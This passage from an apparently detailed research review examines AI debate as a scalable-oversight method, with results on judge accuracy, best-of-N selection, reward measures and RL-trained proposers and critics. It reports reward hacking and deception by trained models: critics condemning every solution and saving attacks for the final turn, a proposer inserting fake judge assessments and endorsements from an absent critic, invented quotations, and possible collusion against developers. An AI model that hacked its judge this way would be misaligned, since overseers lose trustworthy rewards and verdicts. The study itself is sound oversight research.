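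Both conditions are practical forms of assumptions in the theorems. The failed pairings show that language models don't always meet these assumptions, but they are not evidence against the theorems. The failures also show that a developer could check whether models meet the assumptions before relying on debate.

Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. A measure unrelated to debate would still rank the two failures at the bottom one time in ten, and the researchers considered more than one measure. The two conditions also failed together, so we can't tell from the data whether the failure of one alone would be enough to stop debate from helping. When the team later added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss pairing did better with debate than with full consultancy, although its judge scored just as well when it saw only the answer. Whether debate helps evidently depends on the task and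 the comparison as well as on the models.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic present came within three points of the critic's own. If the judge ends up no better than the critic, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's opinion directly. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, addresses the same comparison between an oversight method and simply deferring to the stronger model. Deferring is safe only while the critic is trying to be right. A judge who really checks objections would also protect against a critic who isn't, but this experiment had no such critic.

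### One objection is enough

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from using three rounds instead of one. The extra computing power of a second model doesn't explain the gain either, at least on code, where adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate.

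The finding that rebuttal made no difference is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs no rebuttal because the judge just checks the step that Bob names. Code fits this pattern well, since one input that gives the wrong output proves that the program is faulty. In logic puzzles, the critic can point to where the proposed rule conflicts with the grid.

Longer exchanges should matter more when an objection is too complicated for the judge to check and the debaters have to break it down. Neither these tasks nor the 2024 ones seem to have required that. Elasky and colleagues also limit their conclusion to labelling answers, because speeches that don't change the verdict might still be useful in training.

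### Is a critic that may agree an opponent?

The critic in the Elasky experiments can agree with the proposer, and both can win. One objection is that the game is then no longer adversarial, and the critic only grades the answer and passes its notes to the judge. According to the theorems, an honest debater can beat an opponent who will say anything to win, and a critic with no incentive to mislead cannot test that.

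Elasky and colleagues accept that their critic is closer to a verifier than to an advocate. They chose this design to make the comparison fair. If nobody has to defend a position they reject, any difference between the two formats comes from the critic's contribution.

For training, they have suggested a game that is only partly competitive. The proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, they would get nothing, or lose reward if their answer is wrong. This would discourage lazy agreement, but it requires someone to notice that the shared answer is wrong. On questions that nobody can check, the weak judge would have to notice this without a dissenting debater's help.

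The reply justifies the design, but the objection still stands. These experiments show that an honest second opinion can improve a weaker judge's verdicts. That is useful for training, but it is far from showing that honest debaters beat determined liars. In the 2024 debates with assigned sides, one debater did defend the false answer, and judges did little or no better than they did unaided. Even that debater may have argued less persuasively than it could have, because developers had trained the models to be honest.

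Letting both debaters propose answers, as in the original game, causes a different problem when both answers are wrong. In an earlier experiment, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5 propose solutions to programming tasks. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time with debate and 62% of the time with two consultants. Each debater answered the other's objections confidently, and the judge apparently concluded that one of them had to be right. Compared with a judge who saw no speeches, debate changed 21% of verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

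This situation would not last at the theory's equilibrium, because a debater could win by switching to the correct answer. But this requires a debater who knows the correct answer, and on hard problems there may not be one. A critic avoids this problem if it can say an answer is wrong without offering its own. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines where open-ended argument stops being useful.

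### How much carries over from hidden text

Judges did better with debate than with a consultant assigned a side on every kind of task that Kenton and colleagues tried. Debate's large advantage over an unaided judge on QuALITY mostly did not carry over to other tasks, so most of that improvement probably came from giving the judge evidence it lacked.

The 2026 results show that judges can also benefit when nothing is hidden from them. In the three successful pairings, they made better assessments with a critic than without one. The models were far more capable than those of 2024, but the tasks and debate format had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to better judges.

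All five of these judges also came from the same family as their debaters. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker judge in a 2026 study, warn that a similar resemblance between their judge and debaters limits what their results can tell us about people overseeing superhuman AI. Related models may share blind spots or be unusually good at following each other's arguments.

The tasks were also favourable, because a single input can be enough to show that a program is bad, and the judge can work through that input. A critic of a research plan might object that it relies on a doubtful causal assumption, and checking that objection could take as much expertise as writing the plan. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic would help there too, by turning one vague judgement into several smaller claims, but they have not tested this.

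## Is rising accuracy with stronger debaters evidence for the theory?

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, both when Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling and when Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model to debate. How strongly this supports the theory depends on how likely the same result would be if the theory were wrong.

### The case for yes

The trend could easily have been different, because neither the Elo ratings nor the choice of drafts used the right answers. If persuasiveness were mostly polish, greater skill would have helped both sides equally and accuracy would have stayed flat. If optimisation had helped liars more, accuracy would have fallen.

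In debate, the truthful side's lead grew with stronger debaters, although there was some reason to expect accuracy to fall. Developers train language models to be honest, so the models start out arguing well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room for improvement on the wrong side. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy fell in consultancy. The wrong side had the same room to improve in debate. When they scored 16 drafts of an argument, the scores varied more if the debater was defending the wrong answer, so one might have expected picking the best draft to help liars most.

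The trend also held when the method changed. Khan and colleagues still found it when they looked only at the best-of-N versions of two models, and Arnesen and colleagues found it again when they trained the debaters and used a judge that was harder to fool.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems describe debaters that play perfectly. They don't imply that accuracy rises steadily as imperfect debaters improve.

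Suppose that debaters have skill levels from 1 to 10, and that a debater needs level 3 to construct a misleading argument and level 6 to refute it. Below level 3, neither side has much to say, and the honest debater wins 70% of the time. From level 3 to level 5, the dishonest one nearly always wins. From level 6, the honest one always wins. A study of debaters at levels 1 to 5 would find that accuracy falls with skill, even though the honest debater wins under perfect play. In a different game, accuracy might rise up to level 8 and collapse at level 9, when debaters discover obfuscated arguments. Neither trend would show whether honesty wins at the limit of skill, so the falling one would not refute the theorems.

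The debaters in these experiments were also far from that limit. In the trials with human judges, Khan and colleagues used debaters with ratings from −60 to 141. At those ratings, the strongest debater would beat the weakest about 76% of the time, which is a modest range of skill.

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues comes closest to testing optimal play. In it, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing its pixels. Before each move, a search algorithm with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Strong play therefore gave the honest debater a large advantage in this game, but it did not make up for all of the judge's mistakes.

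### Can best-of-N stand in for training?

In an online discussion of the paper by Khan and colleagues, one reader had expected "more persuasive" debaters to be ones trained against the judge. The researchers had only selected the best of several drafts (best-of-N), so the reader thought the result would generalise much less far. Another participant disagreed, calling best-of-N a really good approximation of reinforcement learning (RL). Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, considered it a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts of RL training", but said that actual training would apply far more pressure and produce a wider spread of ratings.

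Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both make persuasive arguments more common, but best-of-N can make an argument at most N times as common. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge. With 16 drafts to choose from, best-of-N would use the trick in about one argument in 625. If the trick comes up during reinforcement learning, training can reward it repeatedly, making it more common each time, until the debater always uses it.

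Experiments give some support to this worry. In Anthropic's early training runs, the debater learned a formula for defending false answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debaters in a later study learned to hack the judge even though training raised accuracy. Best-of-N can miss rare but decisive rebuttals too, so we can't tell from the ceiling which side would benefit from removing it. The trend that Arnesen and colleagues found with training partly answers the reader's objection, but they trained their debaters only lightly.

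### Other explanations for the trend

Judges may be more accurate with stronger debaters because those debaters are better at finding evidence. A story will usually contain more passages that support the true answer than the false one. If both debaters search well, the quotations they show the judge will favour the true answer more strongly than if both search badly, and the judge will do better even if neither debater refutes anything.

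The debaters' behavior fits this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that best-of-N and critique increased the number of verified quotations in every model family they examined. Weaker debaters also invented more quotations, including some long passages unlike anything in the story. The nearly identical trend that the NYU Alignment Research Group found in double consultancy also fits this explanation.

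A similar explanation applies when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique provided most of the benefit of debate. A stronger critic will spot more errors, so accuracy can rise with the critic's ability even if the two sides never argue with each other. Accuracy gains from better evidence or better criticism would be useful, but they would not show that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

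Another possibility is that the models are bad at lying and tend to concede when they have to defend the wrong answer. The tempting false answers in QuALITY make conceding less common, but when Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, concessions affected another 3% of the questions.

If debaters are bad at arguing for wrong answers, that explains high accuracy more easily than rising accuracy, because this weakness would have to grow as debaters got stronger. That is plausible when comparing different models, since a more capable model may be better at recognizing that its answer is wrong, or may have had more training in honesty. It is less plausible for a single model under best-of-N selection, which discards unconvincing drafts. The same selection made consultants much more convincing when they defended wrong answers. Being bad at arguing for wrong answers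 may therefore explain some of the differences between models, but it doesn't explain the gains from selection or training well.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater can defend a false answer sincerely if it is mistaken. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to isolate the effect of insincerity by using questions with no agreed right answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project after realising the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

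The researchers put 300 questions to four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. Every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time. Each debate had three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates.

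In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, overall Elo ratings ranged from −88 for Gemini to 111 for o3. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Their other results make that interpretation doubtful. Consultants were also more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, although they had no opponent to expose insincere arguments. When GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which, it tended to find the insincere ones clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). The models apparently wrote better arguments for positions they rejected, even though those arguments were less persuasive.

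The judge's own opinions could explain this. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question went to the same side, whichever models were debating. Nobody measured the beliefs of the judge, Haiku, beforehand, but on questions such as whether to look up answers during an online exam, it probably agrees with the other models. A debater defending its own belief would then usually be on the side the judge already favoured.

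Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend. When the prompt described a judge with views opposed to their own, they often switched to the judge's side, but without such a description they rarely abandoned their beliefs (p < 0.0001 for the difference). This is some evidence against the prediction that debaters who are free to choose will move towards correct answers, because they might choose the side the judge already favors. But the study could not test the prediction directly, since its questions had no correct answers.

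### When 80% accuracy rewards lying

Even a trend that owes nothing to better evidence or bad lying could be misleading, because judge accuracy is an average over questions and a debater learns from its reward on each one. Take 100 questions on which judges are 80% accurate, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing:

| | Truth wins with probability 0.8 on every question | Truth always wins on 80 questions and always loses on 20 |
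|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average reward for truth / falsehood | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Questions on which lying pays | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy of a debater that learns which answer pays on each question | 100% | 80% |

In the first case, wrong verdicts happen by chance, so over many debates, arguing for the true answer gets more reward on every question. In the second, training teaches the debater to lie on 20 questions, and more training reinforces the lying.

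Accuracy can even rise while incentives get worse. Suppose the truth initially wins 75% of debates on every question, and training then produces the pattern in the last column. Judge accuracy rises by five points, but the number of questions that reward lying goes from zero to 20.

Repeating the debates would distinguish the two cases. With ten debates per question, the truth would lose most of the debates on fewer than one of the 100 questions in the first case, on average. In the second, it would lose all ten debates on 20 questions.

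Some of the data from Khan and colleagues suggest that a model judge's mistakes do recur. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates several times and took the majority verdict. Their figures imply that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by only four points, and more votes brought no further gain. If every debate had the same chance of a mistake, and each verdict were independent, three votes would have raised accuracy to about 89%, and additional votes would have pushed it towards 100%. The judge evidently repeated many of its mistakes when it judged the same transcript again. It might still have reached the right answer in new debates on those questions, so this doesn't prove that debate would reward lying on them.

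The pattern is easier to see in the digit experiment. The successful lies in the six-pixel game clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A model trained on this game could learn to misreport certain 4s and 5s, even though the honest debater won on almost 89% of images.

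### A benchmark for the reward

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should measure how much a method rewards truth over deception, instead of how often the judge is right. Their measure is the agent score difference:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the same model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A positive difference means the model does better by arguing for the true answer. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

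Judge accuracy can mislead, as when a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would believe a false answer just as readily, so p⊤ and p⊥ are both 1, the score difference is zero, and the model has no incentive to be truthful.

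When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same exchange whichever debater we score. The probabilities then add up to 1, so the score difference contains the same information as the judge's probability for the truth. The new measure is therefore most useful for comparing debate with other methods.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 grade-school problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge had no calculator. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which makes the score difference equal to 2(p⊤ − p⊥).

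| Method | Average score difference | Slope against persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | – |
| One argument, no opponent | 1.23 | 12.1 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −7.2 to 6.8 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.7 to 2.0 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive for truth, though not by much. With identical debaters, the figures for simultaneous debate correspond to an average probability of about 85% for the true answer, compared with 81% for a judge working alone.

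The last column gives the change in score difference for each unit of persuasiveness. All four versions of debate have a positive slope, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that they have reproduced the trend. But the slope is steepest for the method in which the judge reads a single argument, with no opponent. The slopes are rough because there are only five debaters, but on these problems the trend can't be due to the presence of an opponent. Perhaps a stronger model just explains correct mathematics more clearly.

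Their measure of persuasiveness also builds in part of the result. It is the average score a model would earn if it usually argued for whichever answer paid better:

EAS = q log p⊤ + (1 − q) log p⊥

The chance of arguing for the truth, q, rises with the score difference. At the setting they used, and with logarithmic scores, q equals p⊤, the judge's probability for the truth, in a simultaneous debate between identical models. If p⊤ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, persuasiveness rises from −0.50 to −0.33 and the score difference from 1.39 to 2.20. Persuasiveness and the score difference rise together as long as the truth is ahead. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating debaters against other opponents on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

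Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose reporting the worst score difference as well as the average, because one piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could be enough to cause a disaster. The worst difference would also distinguish the two cases of 80% accuracy. If the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.8 on every question, the squared-error version of the score difference is always 1.2. If the probability is 1 on 80 questions and 0 on 20, the average is still 1.2, but the worst value is −2.

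### How far the trend should move us

We can weigh the trend with a likelihood ratio, which is the trend's probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. The figures that follow are invented. If debate works because opponents expose lies, a rising trend might be 70% likely, since the theorems allow for dips. If persuasion had nothing to do with truth, it might be 10% likely. If stronger debaters only find better evidence, it might again be 70% likely.

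The trend is then seven times as likely under the theory as under empty persuasion, but equally likely under the theory and under better evidence. Someone who started by giving each explanation a probability of one third would end up at 47% for the theory, 47% for better evidence and 7% for empty persuasion. The calculation assumes that only one explanation is true, when several could be, but it shows why a striking trend can leave open whether debate rewards honesty.

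The contrast with consultancy doesn't change this much. A lone consultant who gets better at finding evidence will show the judge whatever suits its side, so the better-evidence explanation doesn't predict that accuracy will rise in consultancy either.

The choice of dataset is a further reason for caution. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten benchmarks, and debate did worse than a single model on all of them except TruthfulQA. Claude 2 did no better on tasks such as MMLU after reading debates between copies of GPT-4. Valentine doesn't regard these failures as strong evidence, because the team spent only a few weeks on the experiments, but he pointed out that they had tested the trend only on QuALITY and said he wanted to see it on other datasets. Kenton and colleagues' results were much less clear on tasks where nothing was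 hidden from the judge.

Valentine also said he wouldn't be surprised if human debaters found odd strategies that broke the trend for a model judge. He would not treat this as strong evidence against debate, since current models are much easier to trick than people. By the same reasoning, a rising trend with model judges would not be strong evidence for debate.

Some fairly simple measurements would separate the explanations:

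| Measurement | Result that would favour the theory |
|---|---|
| Give debaters of every strength the same fixed set of quotations | Accuracy still rises with debater strength |
| Use debaters without honesty training, and train them to defend false answers | The truthful side keeps its lead |
| Strengthen only the liar, against an honest debater that can already solve the problem | The liar gains little |
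| Hold many debates on each question at each level of strength | The number of questions on which lying pays falls towards zero |

In 2024, Valentine proposed his own test for when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 debaters would argue before a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4. If the debates didn't improve on GPT-4's own answers, he would lower his opinion of debate.

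## Does reinforcement learning on debates produce correct answers or exploitation of the judge?

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on assigned sides, so their work doesn't show whether debaters who choose their own answers learn to give correct ones. In 2026, two groups tested this by training a proposer and a critic with reinforcement learning, then checking the proposer's answers. In both experiments the answers became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win by misleading the judge.

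### From verdicts to rewards

In the larger experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. Each reasons in private before writing. The judge, whose weights stay fixed, casts eight votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

To train Bob, the researchers sample several critiques of the same solution. Suppose four critiques leave Alice with six, six, four and two of the eight votes, giving Bob rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Algorithms of this kind usually compare each reward with the group's average, here about 0.44, so training would mainly reinforce the last critique.

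The correct answer plays no part in this calculation. If Alice's solution was right, the critique that lost her six votes was misleading, but training reinforces it anyway. Alice's reward doesn't depend directly on the truth either, but she chooses the answer, and correct answers earn her more reward on average as long as the judge, after reading Bob's critique, still accepts them more often than wrong ones.

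### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a smaller experiment from around the same time, which used competition problems from the MATH dataset. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the weaker of two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version of the game, the critic spoke once. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Two comparison runs had no critic, one with rewards from the same judge and one with rewards based on the true answers.

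With the weaker judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. Both debate runs finished above the run with the judge alone and below the run with true answers. When Qwen was the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because Qwen could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly. All of these results come from a single random seed, so the order of the runs might change in a repeat of the experiment.

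Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the long version, after about 50 training steps, the weaker judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, whether or not it contained a mistake. It would also agree with the proposer at first and save its attack for the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with Qwen as the judge.

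A judge this harsh can still reward correct answers more than wrong ones. In an invented example, half of the proposer's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it rightly accepts 10 and rightly rejects 47.5, so its accuracy is 57.5%, not much better than chance. But a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.20, four times that of a wrong one.

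Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics of this for a common training method. The direction of learning depends on

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

The model moves towards correct answers if J is positive and towards wrong ones if J is negative. If J is zero, it drifts without favouring either. In the example, J is 0.15, so the proposer improves.

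It improves slowly, though. Rad and colleagues derive a formula in which the strength of the learning signal is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the judge accepts 12.5% of all answers, so with one verdict per answer the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33, and the signal is about 0.45. A perfect judge would give a signal of 1/0.5 = 2, more than four times as strong. If the proposer makes eight attempts at a problem, the judge will reject all eight about 34% of the time, leaving the algorithm no difference in reward to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that learning is slow when rewards vary little, which is why a more accurate source of rewards isn't always better for training.

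The formula also assumes that the judge's mistakes are random among correct answers and among wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that mistakes a model can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones, sometimes even if they are rare at first. Suppose the judge accepts one of the 50 wrong answers in the example 54% of the time because of its persuasive style, and accepts each of the other 49 only 4% of the time. The average for wrong answers is still 5%, but the persuasive answer now earns more reward than a correct one, so training will make that style more common.

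It therefore matters which player exploits the judge. A critic who persuades the judge to reject nearly everything weakens the training signal, but a proposer who gets wrong answers accepted can reverse it. Experiments by Rad and colleagues give this some support. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 on a coding test when most errors were rejections of correct programs, and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. A model trained with error-free rewards scored 20.8.

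The MATH experiment is only modest evidence for debate. The researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may just come from Qwen learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

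### A larger experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The proposer, Alice, started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. The table shows Alice's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

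| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training on true answers shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge. Debate's share of the possible improvement over training without a critic, calculated from the unrounded figures, is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

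The gain is about two more correct answers per hundred. The percentage of the gap that debate closed is also uncertain, partly because the figure for true answers comes from one run. If the real peak were 75.85%, the bottom of that figure's 95% interval, debate would have closed about 66% of the gap. If the real peak were equally far above the estimate, debate would have closed 34%.

Kenton and colleagues pooled several runs for the other two figures. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds. Three of the four debate runs set different limits on the length of Bob's critique, and the fourth used an alternative prompt. They report that these runs behaved similarly, and they calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. A more cautious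 analysis would treat each run as one observation and compare four debate runs with three runs without a critic.

After the peak, Alice's reward without a critic kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth, also fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers could identify the peak only because they had the correct answers. A developer training on questions that nobody can check wouldn't know when to stop, so a method that doesn't deteriorate matters more than two points of accuracy.

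Part of that stability might come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate they used without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Each step therefore changed her behaviour less, which would delay judge hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. The higher peak and the differences in what Alice learned suggest that Bob did contribute. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much he contributed.

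### What the proposer learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to include passages written as if they were the judge's own assessment or an endorsement from Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions included these passages 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps.

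In one of the published examples, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice says that any selection of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and she always puts letter 9 first. The judge accepts this.

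But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 could go in any of k + 1 places or already be done, which makes k + 2 cases. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. An opponent could have exposed the mistake by asking whether letter 9 might already have been typed.

With a critic present, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called problems faulty, but she did not learn to impersonate Bob. A made-up endorsement from Bob presumably helps little when the real Bob speaks next.

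### What the critic learned

Bob often conceded that a solution was right at the start of training, but rarely did by the end. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles won him some votes but seldom a majority.

Some of Bob's objections were good. In one debate, Alice states a minimum value for an expression, and Bob correctly points out that no positive numbers produce that value. The judge rejects her answer.

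Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for Bob, one to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and one to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both because the reward had overridden the instructions. Prompting a critic to be honest is therefore not enough to ensure that it is, if the developer rewards it for winning.

Kenton and colleagues accept this and compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. But if Bob objects to everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that he objected and has to check the content of the objection. This is harmless in doubly-efficient debate, because Bob names one step and the judge can verify it.

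The judge's task is harder in this experiment than in the theorem, where Alice loses if a single step is false. Here the judge must decide whether her final answer is correct. Even if Bob finds a real gap in her reasoning, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

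They also tested whether Bob could do better if his reward did depend on the truth. They kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob in two separate ways. When he only had to say whether a solution was correct, he learned to do it reasonably well. When he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, he improved slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that finding the truth was easier for Bob than convincing this judge of it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

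### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, and because the judge favoured long critiques, Bob won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If a judge rejects every answer, correct answers earn no more than wrong ones, so J is zero and Alice has no signal to learn from.

The researchers then limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting his private reasoning, with a growing penalty for going over. The limit worked at all three lengths, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

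Doubly-efficient debate restricts Bob even more, allowing him only to name one step, but it includes a proof that this is enough. There is no proof that 150 words are enough to explain a subtle error to a weaker model, and a limit that stops Bob from bluffing may also stop him from making a necessary argument.

The researchers also needed to know the correct answers to choose the limit, because that was how they could see that accuracy had collapsed and change the rules. On questions nobody can check, a developer would have to use a limit that worked on other questions and hope it still worked.

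Two simpler remedies without a critic failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions from Alice, but she learned to exploit the judge even faster than before. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

If debate lets a judge use the debaters' ability, it should help a weaker judge more. To test this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Its verdicts got worse quickly without a critic, more slowly with one critique, and more slowly still when Alice could reply to the critique. Alice's accuracy was also lowest without a critic, higher with one critique, and highest with the reply, which brought it close to the level she had reached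 with the normal judge and one critique.

With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found with prompted models. The experiment with the weakened judge is therefore some of the best evidence that a longer exchange can help when the judge can't decide the answer alone.

The speeches were less encouraging. In front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when Alice could reply than when she could not. Perhaps false claims are less effective when the other player can deny them, even if the denial contains little argument.

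In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give a convincing but wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower but recovered to about its usual peak, and by the end of training she solved problems as if she hadn't been given the instruction. In a version with the weakened judge, they also instructed Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Alice again reached roughly her usual peak, although Bob kept fabricating errors and the judge kept believing him.

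This shows that the reward can overcome an instruction to lie, but debate alone doesn't explain the result, because Alice also recovered in the runs without a critic, where correct answers were still the easiest way to win at first. Kenton and colleagues say that a prompt is a mild test, because a model that has learned a dishonest aim may be harder to correct. They add that debate gives accurate rewards only if both players try their hardest to win. Two models that were already working together against the developer could fool the judge.

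### Had the players stopped improving?

A steady win rate doesn't prove that training has reached an equilibrium, because both players may be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob. Against a fixed opponent, Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies.

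This is what we would expect near an equilibrium, but the players faced only opponents from within 5% of the training run, earlier or later. A strategy that training never tried might still beat both players. Training Bob further while Alice stays fixed, as Buhl and colleagues suggested, would be a harder test. At the plateau, Alice was also less accurate than she was with true answers, and the researchers don't know why. Training under other protocols can settle on a worse outcome, as Guan and Hou (2026) found with prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*.

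### Does the critic have to be trained?

According to the theory, a false answer has to survive the strongest objection anyone can find, so it should matter whether the critic is trying to win. Arcadia Alignment tested this without training, using nested best-of-N. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. For every pair, a judge scored how likely the solution was to be correct. The simulated critic then favoured the critiques that lowered the score most, and the simulated proposer favoured the solutions that scored highest against those critiques.

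Suppose a correct solution scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after three different critiques, and a wrong one scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. On average, the wrong solution scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6. Judging each solution by its strongest critique instead favors the correct one, 0.5 to 0.3. But this method would work against the correct solution if the rare critique that sharply lowered a score were a bluff against it.

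The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, the proof-checking software. When the proposer picked the solutions that the judge preferred, accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points. But on the programming problems, the proposer won more often while its accuracy fell, which is a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

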